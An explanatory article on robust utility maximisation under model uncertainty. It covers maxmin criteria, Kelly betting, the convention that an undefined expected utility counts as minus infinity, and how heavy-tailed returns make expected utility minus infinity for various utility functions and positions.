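# Robust utility maximisation over a set of market models, and why expected utility can be undefined or minus infinity

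## What does it mean to maximise utility when the market model is uncertain?

Robust utility maximisation is a method from decision theory and mathematical finance for choosing investments when the investor does not trust any single probability model of the market. The investor selects a set of models that all seem plausible, scores each trading strategy by its expected utility under the least favourable of them, and picks the strategy with the highest score. However, expected utility is an average, which can be infinite or undefined when rare outcomes are extreme, and a single model with such outcomes is enough to disrupt the ranking of strategies.

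### Strategies, wealth and utility

Take a market with one safe asset and several risky ones. A strategy is a rule saying how much of each risky asset to hold at each time, using only what the investor knows by then. No money enters or leaves along the way, so the investor's terminal wealth W is the starting sum plus all trading gains and losses. With trading dates 1 to T and prices in units of the safe asset, Rásonyi and Meireles-Rodrigues (2019), in *On Utility Maximisation under Model Uncertainty in Discrete-Time Markets*, write it as

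W = w₀ + φ₁·(S₁ − S₀) + … + φ_T·(S_T − S_{T−1}),

where w₀ is starting wealth, S_t the list of risky prices at date t, and φ_t the holdings over period t, which the investor fixes at date t − 1. Someone who starts with 1,000, holds 5 shares while the price goes from 100 to 110, and then holds 2 while it falls to 95, ends with 1,000 + 50 − 30 = 1,020.

Wealth W is random, so comparing strategies means comparing distributions of W. Expected wealth is a poor criterion for doing this. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler with an edge on repeated even-money bets. Staking everything every time maximises the gambler's expected wealth but leads to ruin with probability one if play continues indefinitely. The usual remedy is to maximise expected utility, E_P[U(W)], instead. Here U is a utility function that is increasing (more wealth is better) and concave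 (each extra unit matters less), and P is the market model, a full probabilistic description of how prices move. *α-robust utility maximization with intractable claims* (2026) describes expected utility maximisation as the predominant normative framework for investment since the economist Robert Merton gave it its modern form.

Three families of utility function cover most of the literature, and they differ most at the extremes.

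| Utility | U(W) | Wealth allowed | At the low end | At the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | log W | W > 0 | falls to −∞ as W nears 0 | rises without limit |
| Power, 0 < γ < 1 | W^(1−γ)/(1−γ) | W ≥ 0 | equals 0 at W = 0 | rises without limit |
| Power, γ > 1 | W^(1−γ)/(1−γ) | W > 0 | falls to −∞ as W nears 0 | approaches 0 |
| Exponential, a > 0 | −exp(−aW) | any, including debt | falls to −∞ as debts grow | approaches 0 |

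The logarithmic and power functions make up the CRRA (constant relative risk aversion) family, where γ measures that aversion and the logarithm is the case γ = 1. A CRRA investor facing a given one-period bet stakes the same fraction of wealth whether rich or poor, while an exponential investor stakes the same amount of money. For example, a logarithmic investor would swap an even chance of ending with 50 or 150 for a certain 86.6, a power investor with γ = 2 would swap it for a certain 75, and an exponential investor with a = 0.01 would swap it for a certain amount of about 88.

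### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

All of that assumes the investor has a probability measure P. In *Distributionally Robust Portfolio Maximisation and Marginal Utility Pricing*, Obłój and Wiesel (2021) distinguish three kinds of uncertainty, using terms from the economists Lars Hansen and Massimo Marinacci. Risk is randomness inside a model, such as not knowing how a fair coin will land. Ambiguity is not knowing which model in a given set is right. Misspecification is the possibility that the model, or every model under consideration, is wrong.

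*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, in which a person wins 100 dollars for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. The first urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. People are indifferent between the colours in either urn but would rather bet on the first urn. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn is consistent with both preferences.

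Ambiguity might mean that an investor accepts a model but knows only that average stock returns lie between 4% and 8% a year. If prices also jump, and no model in the set has jumps, the problem is misspecification. The distinction is not sharp because, as Obłój and Wiesel point out, a large enough class of models turns misspecification into ambiguity. A cautious investor therefore has a reason to keep enlarging the set, but a larger set is more likely to include extreme models.

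### The worst case as a criterion

Write 𝒫 for the model set. The robust problem is

sup over strategies φ of [ inf over models P in 𝒫 of E_P[U(W^φ)] ].

The investor finds each strategy's lowest expected utility across the models in the set, then looks for the strategy for which this value is highest. "Sup" and "inf" replace "max" and "min" because a best strategy or a worst model may not exist; there may only be a sequence whose values get ever closer to the sup or inf. The order of the two operations matters because the investor commits to a strategy first, and the worst model may differ from one strategy to the next, as in a game against an opponent who sees the strategy before choosing the market.

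The idea is older than its use in finance. The statistician Abraham Wald had defined minimax decision rules by 1939, according to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) has a section on rules that minimise the maximum risk, by which he meant expected loss. If utility is negative loss, minimax becomes maximin. Wald thought the rule reasonable when the statistician has no prior distribution or does not know it, though he offered this more as a recommendation than as an argument.

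Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave an argument for ranking acts by their worst-case expected utility, where an act is a bet whose prize depends on an unknown state of the world. Their theorem places axioms on a person's preferences over acts. Some are routine: the preferences rank all acts consistently, have no sudden jumps, and favour an act that is at least as good in every state. The two that matter most are certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. Under certainty-independence, mixing each of two acts with the same sure prospect, in the same proportion, never reverses their order. Under uncertainty aversion, someone indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probabilities such that the person ranks acts by the minimum of E_P[u]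 over P in C.

Uncertainty aversion, axiom A.5 in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 journal article, introduces the minimum. *Robust preferences and robust portfolio choice* (Föllmer, Schied and Weber, 2007) illustrates it with two bets. One pays 1,000 in state 0 and nothing in state 1, the other does the reverse, and the probabilities of the states are unknown. If a fair coin decides which bet to hold, the chance of winning is one half in either state. The mixture replaces ambiguity with risk, so it appeals to someone who dislikes ambiguity. The score of such a mixture is at least the average of the two scores, which makes the score concave. Concavity and certainty-independence together make it a minimum of linear functions, each an expectation under one probability. The stronger independence axiom of classical theory allows mixing with any act, sure or not, which makes the score itself linear,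 and C then contains only one probability.

The axioms do not tell an investor which models belong in the set, as Obłój and Wiesel observe, and in practice the result depends mostly on that choice. The pure worst case may also be too pessimistic for some investors who dislike ambiguity, so *α-robust utility maximization with intractable claims* studies investors who weigh the worst case against the best case. Finally, the theorem covers only acts with bounded utility, whose expected utility is always finite, but the utility of wealth in a market is often unbounded.

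### A bet at even odds

The smallest possible market shows the criterion at work. An investor with logarithmic utility and wealth 1 stakes a fraction f on a bet at even odds, ending with 1 + f after a win and 1 − f after a loss. If the probability of winning is q, expected utility is

g(f) = q log(1 + f) + (1 − q) log(1 − f).

The slope of expected log utility, q/(1 + f) − (1 − q)/(1 − f), is zero at f = 2q − 1, where q is the probability of winning and f is the fraction of wealth staked. This is Kelly's formula, although he chose the logarithm for long-run growth rather than to describe a bettor's preferences. A win probability of 0.60 gives a stake of 0.20, which Lynn also calculates in *The Kelly Criterion*, and 0.52 gives 0.04. Staking everything gives an expected utility of minus infinity for any q below 1, because the bettor then has a positive probability of losing all their wealth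 and log 0 is minus infinity.

The table shows expected log wealth, multiplied by 100, for three stakes and three win probabilities.

| Stake | q = 0.60 | q = 0.52 | q = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.08 | −0.24 |
| 0.20 | 2.01 | −1.23 | −2.85 |

Suppose the investor regards win probabilities of 0.60 and 0.52 as both plausible. For any positive stake, the lower probability gives the lower expected utility, so the worst-case score is the curve for q = 0.52. The best stake is therefore 0.04, and the optimistic model does not affect it. Betting as if q were 0.60 would score −1.23 in the worst case. The cautious stake scores 0.08 in the worst case, but if q is 0.60, it scores 1.29 less than the best stake for that model.

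If the lower probability is 0.48 instead of 0.52, the robust stake is zero. A bet on winning loses expected utility under q = 0.48, and a bet on the other side loses it under q = 0.60, so only abstaining avoids a negative score. *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (Aboussalah, 2026) states the general principle that a maxmin investor holds no risky asset if, under some plausible model, every traded asset's price equals its expected payoff. Here that model is a fair coin, which is not in the set but is a mixture of the two models that are (one sixth of 0.60 and five sixths of 0.48). Adding mixtures to a set does not change the worst case, and *Distributional Robust Kelly Gambling* (Sun and Boyd, 2018) uses this fact to simplify its computations. The two models also show why the order of sup and inf matters. An investor who learned q before betting could back the likelier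 side and score at least 0.08 under either model, while one who must bet first can guarantee only zero.

Sun and Boyd also consider a larger race, with 20 horses and 190 possible pairs for the first two places. They let each pair's probability differ by up to 26% from its nominal value. With the ordinary Kelly bets, wealth grows at 4.3% under the nominal probabilities and at −2.2% in the worst case for those bets. With the robust bets, it grows at 2.2% under the nominal probabilities and at 0.7% in their worst case.

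### Two ways to write the model set

In the betting example, each model assigned probabilities to the same two outcomes. Most of the literature similarly uses a single space containing every possible price path, and the model set is a collection of probabilities on that space.

Rásonyi and Meireles-Rodrigues do the reverse. They fix a single probability space, with its source of randomness and its flow of information, and let the price process vary. The coin fits this form too. Draw one random number evenly between 0 and 1; in one model the bet wins if the number is below 0.60, in the other if it is below 0.52. Chau and Rásonyi (2018), in *Robust utility maximization in markets with transaction costs*, give the standard market example, a robust version of the Black–Scholes model. There the price follows

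dS = S(μ dt + σ dB),

where B is Brownian motion (continuous random noise), μ is the average growth rate and σ the volatility. The investor knows only a range for each of the two numbers. Every pair (μ, σ) in those ranges turns the same noise B into a different price path.

The robust problem looks almost the same in this form, except that the infimum is over price processes instead of probabilities. But each strategy now produces a family of terminal wealths, one for each process, so the investor ranks strategies rather than payoffs. The two forms also allow different strategies. On a space of price paths, "sell when the price falls below 90" is a single strategy. The second form excludes this rule because holdings there depend on the underlying information and must be the same for every candidate process, while the rule would give different holdings for different (μ, σ). However, holdings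 in the second form can respond to economic news that prices do not reflect. Chau and Rásonyi conclude that neither form strictly contains the other. They find the first more general in spirit, and the second easier to handle and closer to how practitioners estimate parameters, since an estimate with a confidence range is already a set of models.

The choice of form matters when volatility is uncertain. A model set is dominated if there is a reference probability such that every event with probability zero under it also has probability zero under every model in the set. Uncertainty about μ alone normally leaves the set dominated, but uncertainty about σ does not, at least in continuous time. The sum of squared log returns over a year converges to σ² as the time grid gets finer, and σ² is 0.04 for a volatility of 20% and 0.09 for 30%. The paths that one model produces with probability one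 therefore have probability zero under the other. Carassus and Ferhoune (2024), in *Nonconcave Robust Utility Maximization under Projective Determinacy*, recount that the first solutions of the maxmin problem assumed a dominated set and so excluded uncertain volatility. Without domination, "with probability one" has to mean "with probability one under every model", and the measure theory becomes hard enough that their existence theorem relies on an extra axiom of set theory. The second form avoids much of this difficulty because a single probability still determines which events are impossible, however different the price processes are.

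### Arbitrage and admissible strategies

An arbitrage is a strategy that starts from nothing, never loses and sometimes gains. If one exists, no strategy is best for an investor who always wants more, because the investor can keep scaling up the arbitrage. With one trading period and no redundant assets, ruling out arbitrage means that every risky position has some chance of a gain and some chance of a loss.

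Rásonyi and Meireles-Rodrigues require only one price process in the set to be free of arbitrage, provided the others do not move in directions in which that one never moves. This is weaker than it may sound, and the coin example shows why it can be enough. A model in which the bet always wins allows arbitrage on its own. Adding it to the set {0.60, 0.52} changes nothing, because the worst case for anyone betting on a win is still 0.52. For utility functions without an upper bound, Rásonyi and Meireles-Rodrigues make stronger assumptions.

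A strategy is admissible if the investor could carry it out whichever model is right. For logarithmic and power utility, Föllmer and colleagues require that wealth never fall below zero. Exponential utility allows debt, so it has a different condition. Since an admissible strategy must meet the condition under every model, enlarging the model set can also leave fewer admissible strategies. If a share can lose almost all its value in one period under some model, and can rise without limit under some model, an investor who must stay solvent can neither borrow to buy it nor sell it short.

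If U(w₀) is finite, holding only the safe asset passes every such test, because it yields U(w₀) under every model, as Rásonyi and Meireles-Rodrigues note. The value of the robust problem is therefore at least U(w₀), even if every strategy that takes risk scores minus infinity.

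## When is an expected utility minus infinity, and when is it undefined?

An expected utility can be minus infinity even though no single outcome has infinite disutility. To see how, split utility into its positive part, U⁺ = max(U, 0), and its negative part, U⁻ = max(−U, 0), so that U = U⁺ − U⁻. Neither part is ever below zero, and a random quantity that never falls below zero always has an expectation, either a finite number or +∞. Expected utility is the difference

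E[U(W)] = E[U⁺(W)] − E[U⁻(W)],

provided at least one of the two terms is finite. If both are infinite, the subtraction has no answer.

### The four cases

A coin game can produce every case. Someone tosses a fair coin until the first head, which comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ. The table lists four ways to assign utility to n.

| Utility if the first head comes on toss n | E[U⁺] | E[U⁻] | Expected utility |
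|---|---|---|---|
| n | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2ⁿ | ∞ | 0 | +∞ |
| −2ⁿ | 0 | ∞ | −∞ |
| (−2)ⁿ | ∞ | ∞ | undefined |

The game with utility 2ⁿ is the St Petersburg game, in which each possible toss adds 1 to the sum. With utility (−2)ⁿ, the possible tosses add −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on. Adding them in that order gives totals that alternate between −1 and 0, while adding two gains for every loss gives a total that grows without limit. The outcomes of a gamble have no natural order, so there is no reason to prefer either result, and the expected utility is undefined.

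Continuous distributions have the same problem. The standard Cauchy distribution is a symmetric bell-shaped curve with tail index 1. Cutting off both tails at distance N from 0 and letting N grow gives an average of 0, but cutting the right tail at 2N instead gives a limit of about 0.22.

Adding a constant c to U changes the expectations of its positive and negative parts by at most |c| each, so the arbitrary choice of zero on the utility scale does not affect whether they are finite. Exponential utility and power utility with γ above 1 are always negative, so their expectation can be −∞ but never undefined. Power utility with γ below 1 is never negative, so its expectation is either finite or +∞. The positive and negative parts can both have infinite expectation only if U is unbounded above and below, as the logarithm is.

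### One utility function, three regimes

The following function covers negative as well as positive wealth:

U(x) = x for x < 0, and U(x) = 2(√(1 + x) − 1) for x ≥ 0.

The two pieces meet at U(0) = 0. The slope is 1 below zero and 1/√(1 + x) above it, so it is always positive and never rises, which makes U increasing and concave. A loss of 99 lowers utility by 99, while a gain of 99 raises it by only 18. *Discrete time optimal investment under model uncertainty* (Carassus and Ferhoune, 2023) uses a function of the same shape, with a general exponent in place of the square root.

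Suppose there is one trading period and one risky asset. Each unit of the asset gains ½ + Z, where Z is as likely to be positive as negative and

P(|Z| > x) = x^(−α) for x ≥ 1.

The gain is a premium of ½, which gives the investor a reason to hold the asset, plus Z, which has symmetric power-law tails with index α. For simplicity, starting wealth is 0. A different starting wealth would change the finite numbers below but not the thresholds. An investor who holds φ units ends with wealth φ(½ + Z).

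We can sort the large losses into bands, each covering losses twice as big as the band before. From one band to the next, the probability falls by a factor of 2^α and the disutility doubles, so the contribution to E[U⁻] is multiplied by 2^(1−α). The sum over all bands is finite only if this ratio is below 1, which means α > 1. For large gains, utility grows like the square root of the gain, so the ratio is 2^(½−α) and E[U⁺] is finite only if α > ½.

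| Tail index α | Chance that \|Z\| exceeds 1,000 | Ratio between loss bands | Ratio between gain bands | Expected utility of any non-zero position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 0.25 | 0.18 | finite |
| 0.8 | 1 in 250 | 1.15 | 0.81 | −∞ |
| 0.4 | 1 in 16 | 1.52 | 1.07 | undefined |

In these rows, expected utility is finite if α is above 1, minus infinity if α is above ½ but no more than 1, and undefined if α is ½ or less. At α = 1, each of the infinitely many loss bands contributes about the same amount, so the losses sum to minus infinity.

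For α = 3, holding one unit of the asset gives E[U⁺] = 0.72 and E[U⁻] = 0.50, so the expected utility is 0.22. The safe asset gives U(0) = 0. The best holding is about 1.5 units, with an expected utility of 0.24.

Any concave, increasing utility that is finite at every wealth level, including negative ones, falls at least as fast as some straight line as wealth decreases, so expected disutility is infinite whenever the expected loss is infinite. It also rises no faster than a straight line as wealth increases, so expected utility can be undefined only if the expected gain is infinite.

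### Why a smaller position does not help

Reducing a position in a heavy-tailed asset does not make an infinite expected disutility finite, because expected disutility is proportional to the position size φ. With α = 0.8, cutting the position to a millionth of its size makes any given large loss about 63,000 times less likely, but the tail index stays at 0.8. Selling the asset short does not help either, because the gains have the same tail as the losses.

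With α = 3, expected utility therefore changes smoothly with the holding, from 0 at no holding to 0.16 at half a unit and 0.22 at one unit. With α = 0.8, it is 0 at no holding and −∞ everywhere else. An investor with this utility function would accept a sure loss of a trillion to get rid of a millionth of a unit. Only the safe asset avoids an expected utility of −∞, because it yields U(w₀) under every model.

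### A light tail and a heavy tail in the same set

Suppose the investor considers both α = 3 and α = 0.4 plausible. One unit of the asset is a sound investment under α = 3, with an expected utility of 0.22, but its expected utility is undefined under α = 0.4. The investor therefore cannot calculate the worst case, which should be the lower of the two values.

Expected utility can still be undefined if the investor averages over the models instead of taking the worst. If the investor puts a weight of one in a million on α = 0.4 and the rest on α = 3, the positive and negative parts of utility both still have infinite expectation under the mixture, so its expected utility is undefined.

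Papers on robust utility maximisation usually treat ∞ − ∞ as −∞ by convention. Rásonyi and Meireles-Rodrigues include this rule in their definition of an optimal portfolio. Carassus and Ferhoune define an integral that equals the ordinary one when the integral of the positive or negative part is finite, and −∞ otherwise.

The next table compares this rule with the opposite one. It shows the worst-case score of one unit of the asset.

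| Tail indices in the model set | If ∞ − ∞ = −∞ | If ∞ − ∞ = +∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 and 0.8 | −∞ | −∞ |
| 3 and 0.4 | −∞ | 0.22 |

If an undefined expectation were instead set to +∞, a model that produced one could never lower the worst-case score. Replacing the tail index 0.8 with 0.4 makes extreme losses more common, yet it would raise the score from −∞ to 0.22. If α = 0.4 were the only model, every risky position would score +∞, and the investor would prefer any of them to a safe one.

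Concavity is another reason to set an undefined expected utility to −∞. In the model with α = 0.4, holding one unit and selling one unit short both have undefined expected utility, while holding nothing, the position halfway between them, scores 0. Under the −∞ rule, the scores for holding −1, 0 and 1 units are −∞, 0 and −∞, which is consistent with concavity. Under the +∞ rule they are +∞, 0 and +∞, so the halfway position scores lower than the other two, which violates concavity even though the utility function itself is concave. Carassus and Ferhoune describe the −∞ convention as crucial for this reason, because they solve a problem with many trading dates by working backwards one period at a time and need the score to stay concave at every step.

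### The opposite rule in Bertsekas and Shreve

The standard mathematical reference on such backward calculations, *Stochastic Optimal Control* (Bertsekas and Shreve, 1978), uses the other convention and sets ∞ − ∞ equal to +∞. This rule makes it possible to integrate cost functions that are unbounded above and below, as *Measure Theoretic Issues in Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2012) explains. *Alternative Theoretical Frameworks for Finite Horizon Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimal Control* (Shreve and Bertsekas, 1978) uses the same rule to ensure that every policy has a cost.

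The two conventions differ less than they seem to, because each assigns the worst possible value to an integral that is undefined. Bertsekas and Shreve minimise expected cost, so their worst value is +∞. If cost is negative utility, this corresponds to a utility of −∞. Carassus and Ferhoune prove more generally that integrating −f under one convention gives minus the integral of f under the other.

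Because of the switch, Carassus and Ferhoune have to adapt theorems by Bertsekas and Shreve about which functions remain measurable, meaning regular enough to integrate, after one takes an expectation. Some of the theorems carry over by a change of sign. For functions that arise from taking the lowest value over a set of models, Carassus and Ferhoune cap the positive part at a level n, apply the original theorem, and then let n grow.

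### Which strategies drop out

Once ∞ − ∞ counts as −∞, the positive part of utility cannot rescue a strategy. If E[U⁻] is infinite under any model in the set, expected utility under that model is −∞, whatever E[U⁺] may be, and so is the worst-case score. The safe strategy scores U(w₀), which is finite, so the investor can discard every such strategy without changing the value of the problem. What remains is the set of strategies for which

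E_P[U⁻(W)] < ∞ under every model P.

Rásonyi and Meireles-Rodrigues start with all strategies and derive this restriction, remarking that an investment with "infinite disappointment" in even one model can never be optimal. Carassus and Ferhoune include the restriction in their definition of an admissible strategy, then point out that allowing the excluded strategies would give the same value. For an investor who considers α = 3 and α = 0.4, both approaches leave only the safe asset, however many other models favour the risky one.

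The restriction does not remove every strategy with a score of −∞. Suppose the set contains a model for every α above 1 and up to 3. Holding one unit of the asset has a finite expected utility under each model, so the strategy passes the test. But E[U⁻] is about 50 at α = 1.01 and 500 at α = 1.001, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1, while E[U⁺] stays bounded. The worst-case score is therefore −∞. Carassus and Ferhoune exclude such sets by assuming that, for each fixed holding over a single period, one finite bound on expected disutility covers all the models.

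Rásonyi and Meireles-Rodrigues consider a set containing every possible price process. If the utility function is finite at all wealth levels, every strategy except the safe one has a worst-case expected utility of −∞, so the problem becomes trivial.

### Judgement or bookkeeping?

For tail indices above ½ and up to 1, E[U⁺] is finite and E[U⁻] is infinite, so expected utility is −∞ by the definition of expectation, with no extra convention needed. Anyone who finds this too harsh is objecting to the utility function or the model. The objection may be reasonable, since utility with no upper bound also leads to strange choices. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* recounts an argument by the economist Robert Aumann that if utility had no upper bound, then for any positive probability, however small, there would be a prize so good that people would prefer a gamble offering it with that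 probability to a long and happy life.

The convention applies only when both parts are infinite. Even then, an investor who left undefined strategies out of the comparison would arrive at the same value and the same best strategies. The convention also never ranks strategy A below strategy B if A always ends with at least as much wealth. In that case, A's expected disutility is no greater than B's, so A cannot be excluded unless B is too.

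As a ranking, though, the convention is a judgement, more convincing in some cases than in others. It suits the asset with α = 0.4, because over n independent draws the total utility from gains grows roughly like n^1.25 and the total disutility from losses like n^2.5, so average utility tends to −∞. If the losses instead have tail index 0.9 and the gains 0.2, both parts are still infinite and the convention still gives −∞, but the average over n draws tends to +∞.

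An example adapted from Carassus and Ferhoune is harder to dismiss, because the price moves by only 1 in either direction. Before trading, the investor learns the probability p that the price will rise, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With the utility function above, the best holding for p of at least ½ is (p/(1 − p))² − 1 units, and a mirror-image short position is best for lower p. The best holding is 80 units at p = 0.9, with an expected utility of 6.4, and 9,800 units at p = 0.99, with an expected utility of 96. Once p is known, this plan is better than holding nothing unless p is exactly ½, when the two are the same. Before p is known, however, both parts of the plan's expected utility are infinite, because the holdings themselves have a heavy tail. Under the convention, the plan therefore ranks below holding nothing.

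Carassus and Ferhoune accept that result and treat the plan as inadmissible. They use the example to show why their existence theorem needs a condition on how close the market can come to offering a sure gain. In their later paper on non-concave utility, they instead assume, for each model separately, that the expectations in their backward calculation are well defined.

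## How do heavy-tailed returns make expected utility minus infinity?

The utility function with three regimes fell linearly as losses grew, so its expected value could be −∞ only if the expected loss was infinite. Standard utility functions fall much faster. Exponential utility does so as debts grow, and logarithmic utility and power utility with γ above 1 do so as wealth nears zero. Their expected value can be −∞ even when returns have a finite mean and variance. Whether this happens depends on the utility function and on whether the investor buys the asset, borrows to buy more of it, or sells it short. Prices are again in units of the safe asset, so cash earns nothing.

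### Exponential utility

Let G be the gain on one unit of an asset. An investor with utility −exp(−aW) who starts with w₀ and holds φ units has expected utility

E[U(W)] = −exp(−aw₀) · E[exp(−aφG)].

The last factor is the moment-generating function of the gain, M(t) = E[exp(tG)], at t = −aφ. Expected utility is −∞ exactly when M(−aφ) is infinite.

If G is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, then M(−aφ) = exp(−aφm + a²φ²s²/2), which is finite for every position. The best φ maximises φm − aφ²s²/2, the expected gain minus a penalty for variance. Expected utility and mean-variance analysis therefore agree exactly in this case (*Portfolio Construction with Gaussian Mixture Returns and Exponential Utility via Convex Optimization*, 2022). With m = 5, s = 20 and a = 0.01, the best holding is 1.25 units, which is worth as much to the investor as a sure gain of 3.1.

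Now suppose the gain instead follows a Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped with power-law tails and has a tail index equal to its number of degrees of freedom. The probability of a loss falls like a power of its size while the disutility grows exponentially, so M(t) is infinite for every t except 0. Every non-zero position, long or short, therefore has an expected utility of −∞, even with 100 degrees of freedom, when the distribution looks almost normal.

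The losses that make expected utility minus infinity are far larger than anyone would observe. With 10 degrees of freedom, the same mean of 5 and standard deviation of 20, and a holding of 1.25 units, larger losses contribute less and less to expected disutility until they reach about 870 per unit, which is more than 40 standard deviations. Beyond that point, the contributions grow. A loss that large has a probability of about 1 in 7 trillion, so a simulation with a million random draws would almost certainly give an ordinary finite average.

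Spreading money over several independent assets of this kind does not help, because the moment-generating function of the total is a product of factors that are each infinite. If losses have an infinite mean, diversifying can even increase the risk. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) shows that for independent losses following the same Pareto law (a pure power law) with infinite mean, diversifying never lowers the risk under any measure that assigns more risk to larger losses.

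Unlike the prices of these assets, a share price cannot fall below zero, so someone who buys shares can lose no more than they cost. Utility therefore has a lower limit, and its expectation is finite whatever the distribution of returns. Expected utility also stays finite if the investor borrows to buy the shares, because exponential utility is defined for negative wealth.

A short seller's loss has no limit. In the lognormal model the log-return X is normal and the final price is S₀ exp(X), so the disutility of one share sold short grows like exp(aS₀ exp(X)). This grows faster than the normal density declines, so any short sale has expected utility −∞, even though every moment of the lognormal distribution is finite. The divergence again comes from very unlikely prices. For one share sold short at 100, with a = 0.01 and a volatility of 20%, the price would have to rise more than a hundredfold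 in a year before the contributions to expected disutility began to grow.

### Logarithmic and power utility over one period

Let π be the share of wealth in a stock and R the ratio of its final price to its initial price. With no trading in between, wealth ends at

W = w₀(1 − π + πR).

An investor with π above 1 has borrowed to buy stock, and one with π below 0 has sold it short.

A leveraged investor (π > 1) loses everything if the price falls by a fraction 1/π, which is one half when π = 2. If γ is 1 or more, any positive probability of such a fall makes expected utility −∞, as it did for the bettor who staked everything, whatever the shape of the tail. In a lognormal model with a volatility of 20% and a median return of zero, the probability that the price at least halves over a year is about 1 in 3,800. Over a month the probability is tiny, but the expected utility of the position with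 π = 2 is still −∞. The same happens to short positions if the price can rise far enough. A doubling wipes out an investor with π = −1, and a tripling wipes out one with π = −0.5.

With π = 1, wealth is w₀ exp(X), which is always positive. For γ other than 1, expected utility is

E[U(W)] = w₀^(1−γ) · E[exp((1−γ)X)] / (1−γ).

This is again a moment-generating function, now of the log-return evaluated at 1 − γ, as Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2012) note in *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility*. If γ is above 1, large negative log-returns matter most. Expected utility is finite if the log-return is normal, but it is −∞ if the left tail follows a power law, however large the tail index. Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, calls the existence of expected utility fragile for this family because it can depend on small changes in the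 assumed distribution or in prior information.

Expected logarithmic utility can stay finite under heavier tails. At full investment it equals log w₀ + E[X], which is finite whenever the mean log-return E[X] is finite. This holds when X follows a Student-t distribution with more than one degree of freedom.

Diversifying a fully invested portfolio does not make expected utility finite when γ is above 1. If n stocks have independent log-returns with left-tail index α, the portfolio's return is at most that of its best stock, and the best log-return among the n has left-tail index nα. This tail is thinner than a single stock's, but it is still a power law, so expected utility remains −∞.

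Keeping some cash prevents expected utility from being minus infinity. If the fraction π invested in the stock satisfies 0 ≤ π < 1, wealth cannot fall below w₀(1 − π), so utility has a lower limit. For γ = 3 and w₀ = 1, utility is −1/(2W²). Holding only cash gives −0.5, and investing 90% gives at least −50, even if the stock becomes worthless.

The next table shows how much this protection depends on the amount of cash. The log-return has a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 20%. The last column gives an upper limit on the expected disutility from crashes at least as large as the loss in the first column.

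| Share invested | Lowest possible utility | Chance of such a crash | Expected disutility from it, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −50 | 1 in 26,000 | 0.002 |
| 99% | −5,000 | 1 in 390,000 | 0.013 |
| 99.9% | −500,000 | 1 in 2 million | 0.26 |
| 99.99% | −50 million | 1 in 6 million | 8 |

At 100% there is no lower limit, and expected utility is −∞. In this example, holding 1% in cash is enough to make extreme crashes almost irrelevant.

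In *Investing for the Long Run when Returns Are Predictable*, Barberis (2000) compared stock allocations for investors with power utility who estimate the return model from limited data, which thickens the tails of the return distribution they use. He considered allocations only up to 99%, because expected utility at 100% is −∞. He calculated each expectation from a million random draws, which would have given a finite number even at 100%.

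### Risk aversion below 1

For γ below 1, utility is never negative while the investor stays solvent, but large gains can make expected utility +∞. Utility grows like W^(1−γ), so its expectation is +∞ if E[R^(1−γ)] is infinite. If R itself has a power-law upper tail with index α, this happens when α is 1 − γ or less. For an investor with γ = 0.5, expected utility is therefore finite only if α is above ½.

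A power-law upper tail in the log-return is far more extreme, because R is its exponential. Every long position then has an expected utility of +∞, even one with 1% in the stock, so expected utility can't rank them. In a worst-case problem this matters less than an expected utility of −∞, because the worst case is still finite if another model gives a finite value.

In *Robust Utility Maximization with Lévy Processes*, Neufeld and Nutz (2015) need a condition of this kind for markets in which the drift, volatility and jumps are all uncertain. For γ of 1 or less, they require a single finite bound on large jumps across the whole model set, with the jumps weighted roughly as the utility function weights them. For γ above 1, they need no restriction on how thick the tail of the jumps is, because utility has an upper limit and the investor can avoid positions that large falls would ruin.

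### The range of losses and the thickness of the tail

Expected utility can be −∞ because wealth has a positive probability, however small, of reaching a level where utility is −∞. It can also be −∞ because the probabilities of larger losses fall too slowly as wealth approaches that level or as debts grow.

When an asset's gains are normally distributed, an exponential investor can hold any amount of it because the tails are thin, but a CRRA investor can hold none because the loss could exceed any amount of wealth.

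The table covers a single period without trading. "Gain" means the change in price, which can exceed the initial price in either direction, so the price can become negative. A model of the log-return keeps the price positive. The Student-t distributions have more than one degree of freedom. Negative wealth has utility −∞ for every CRRA investor, including those with γ below 1.

| Utility | Return law | Short | Long, with some cash | Fully invested | Leveraged |
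|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Normal gain | finite | finite | finite | finite |
| Exponential | Student-t gain | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| Exponential | Normal or Student-t log-return | −∞ | finite | finite | finite |
| CRRA, any γ | Normal or Student-t gain | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| CRRA, any γ | Normal log-return | −∞ | finite | finite | −∞ |
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | Student-t log-return | −∞ | finite | finite | −∞ |
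| Power, γ > 1 | Student-t log-return | −∞ | finite | −∞ | −∞ |
| Power, γ < 1 | Student-t log-return | −∞ | +∞ | +∞ | −∞ |

### Why continuous trading hides the danger of leverage

The best-known portfolio model seems to contradict the table. In the Black–Scholes market, log-returns are normal, yet a CRRA investor who trades continuously may borrow heavily. With growth rate μ, volatility σ and a constant share π in the stock, wealth at time T is

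W = w₀ exp((πμ − π²σ²/2)T + πσB_T),

where B_T is the value of the Brownian motion at time T. An exponential is always positive, so wealth never reaches zero, whatever π is. The best share is μ/(γσ²). For a growth rate of 7% and a volatility of 15%, a logarithmic investor puts 311% of wealth in the stock.

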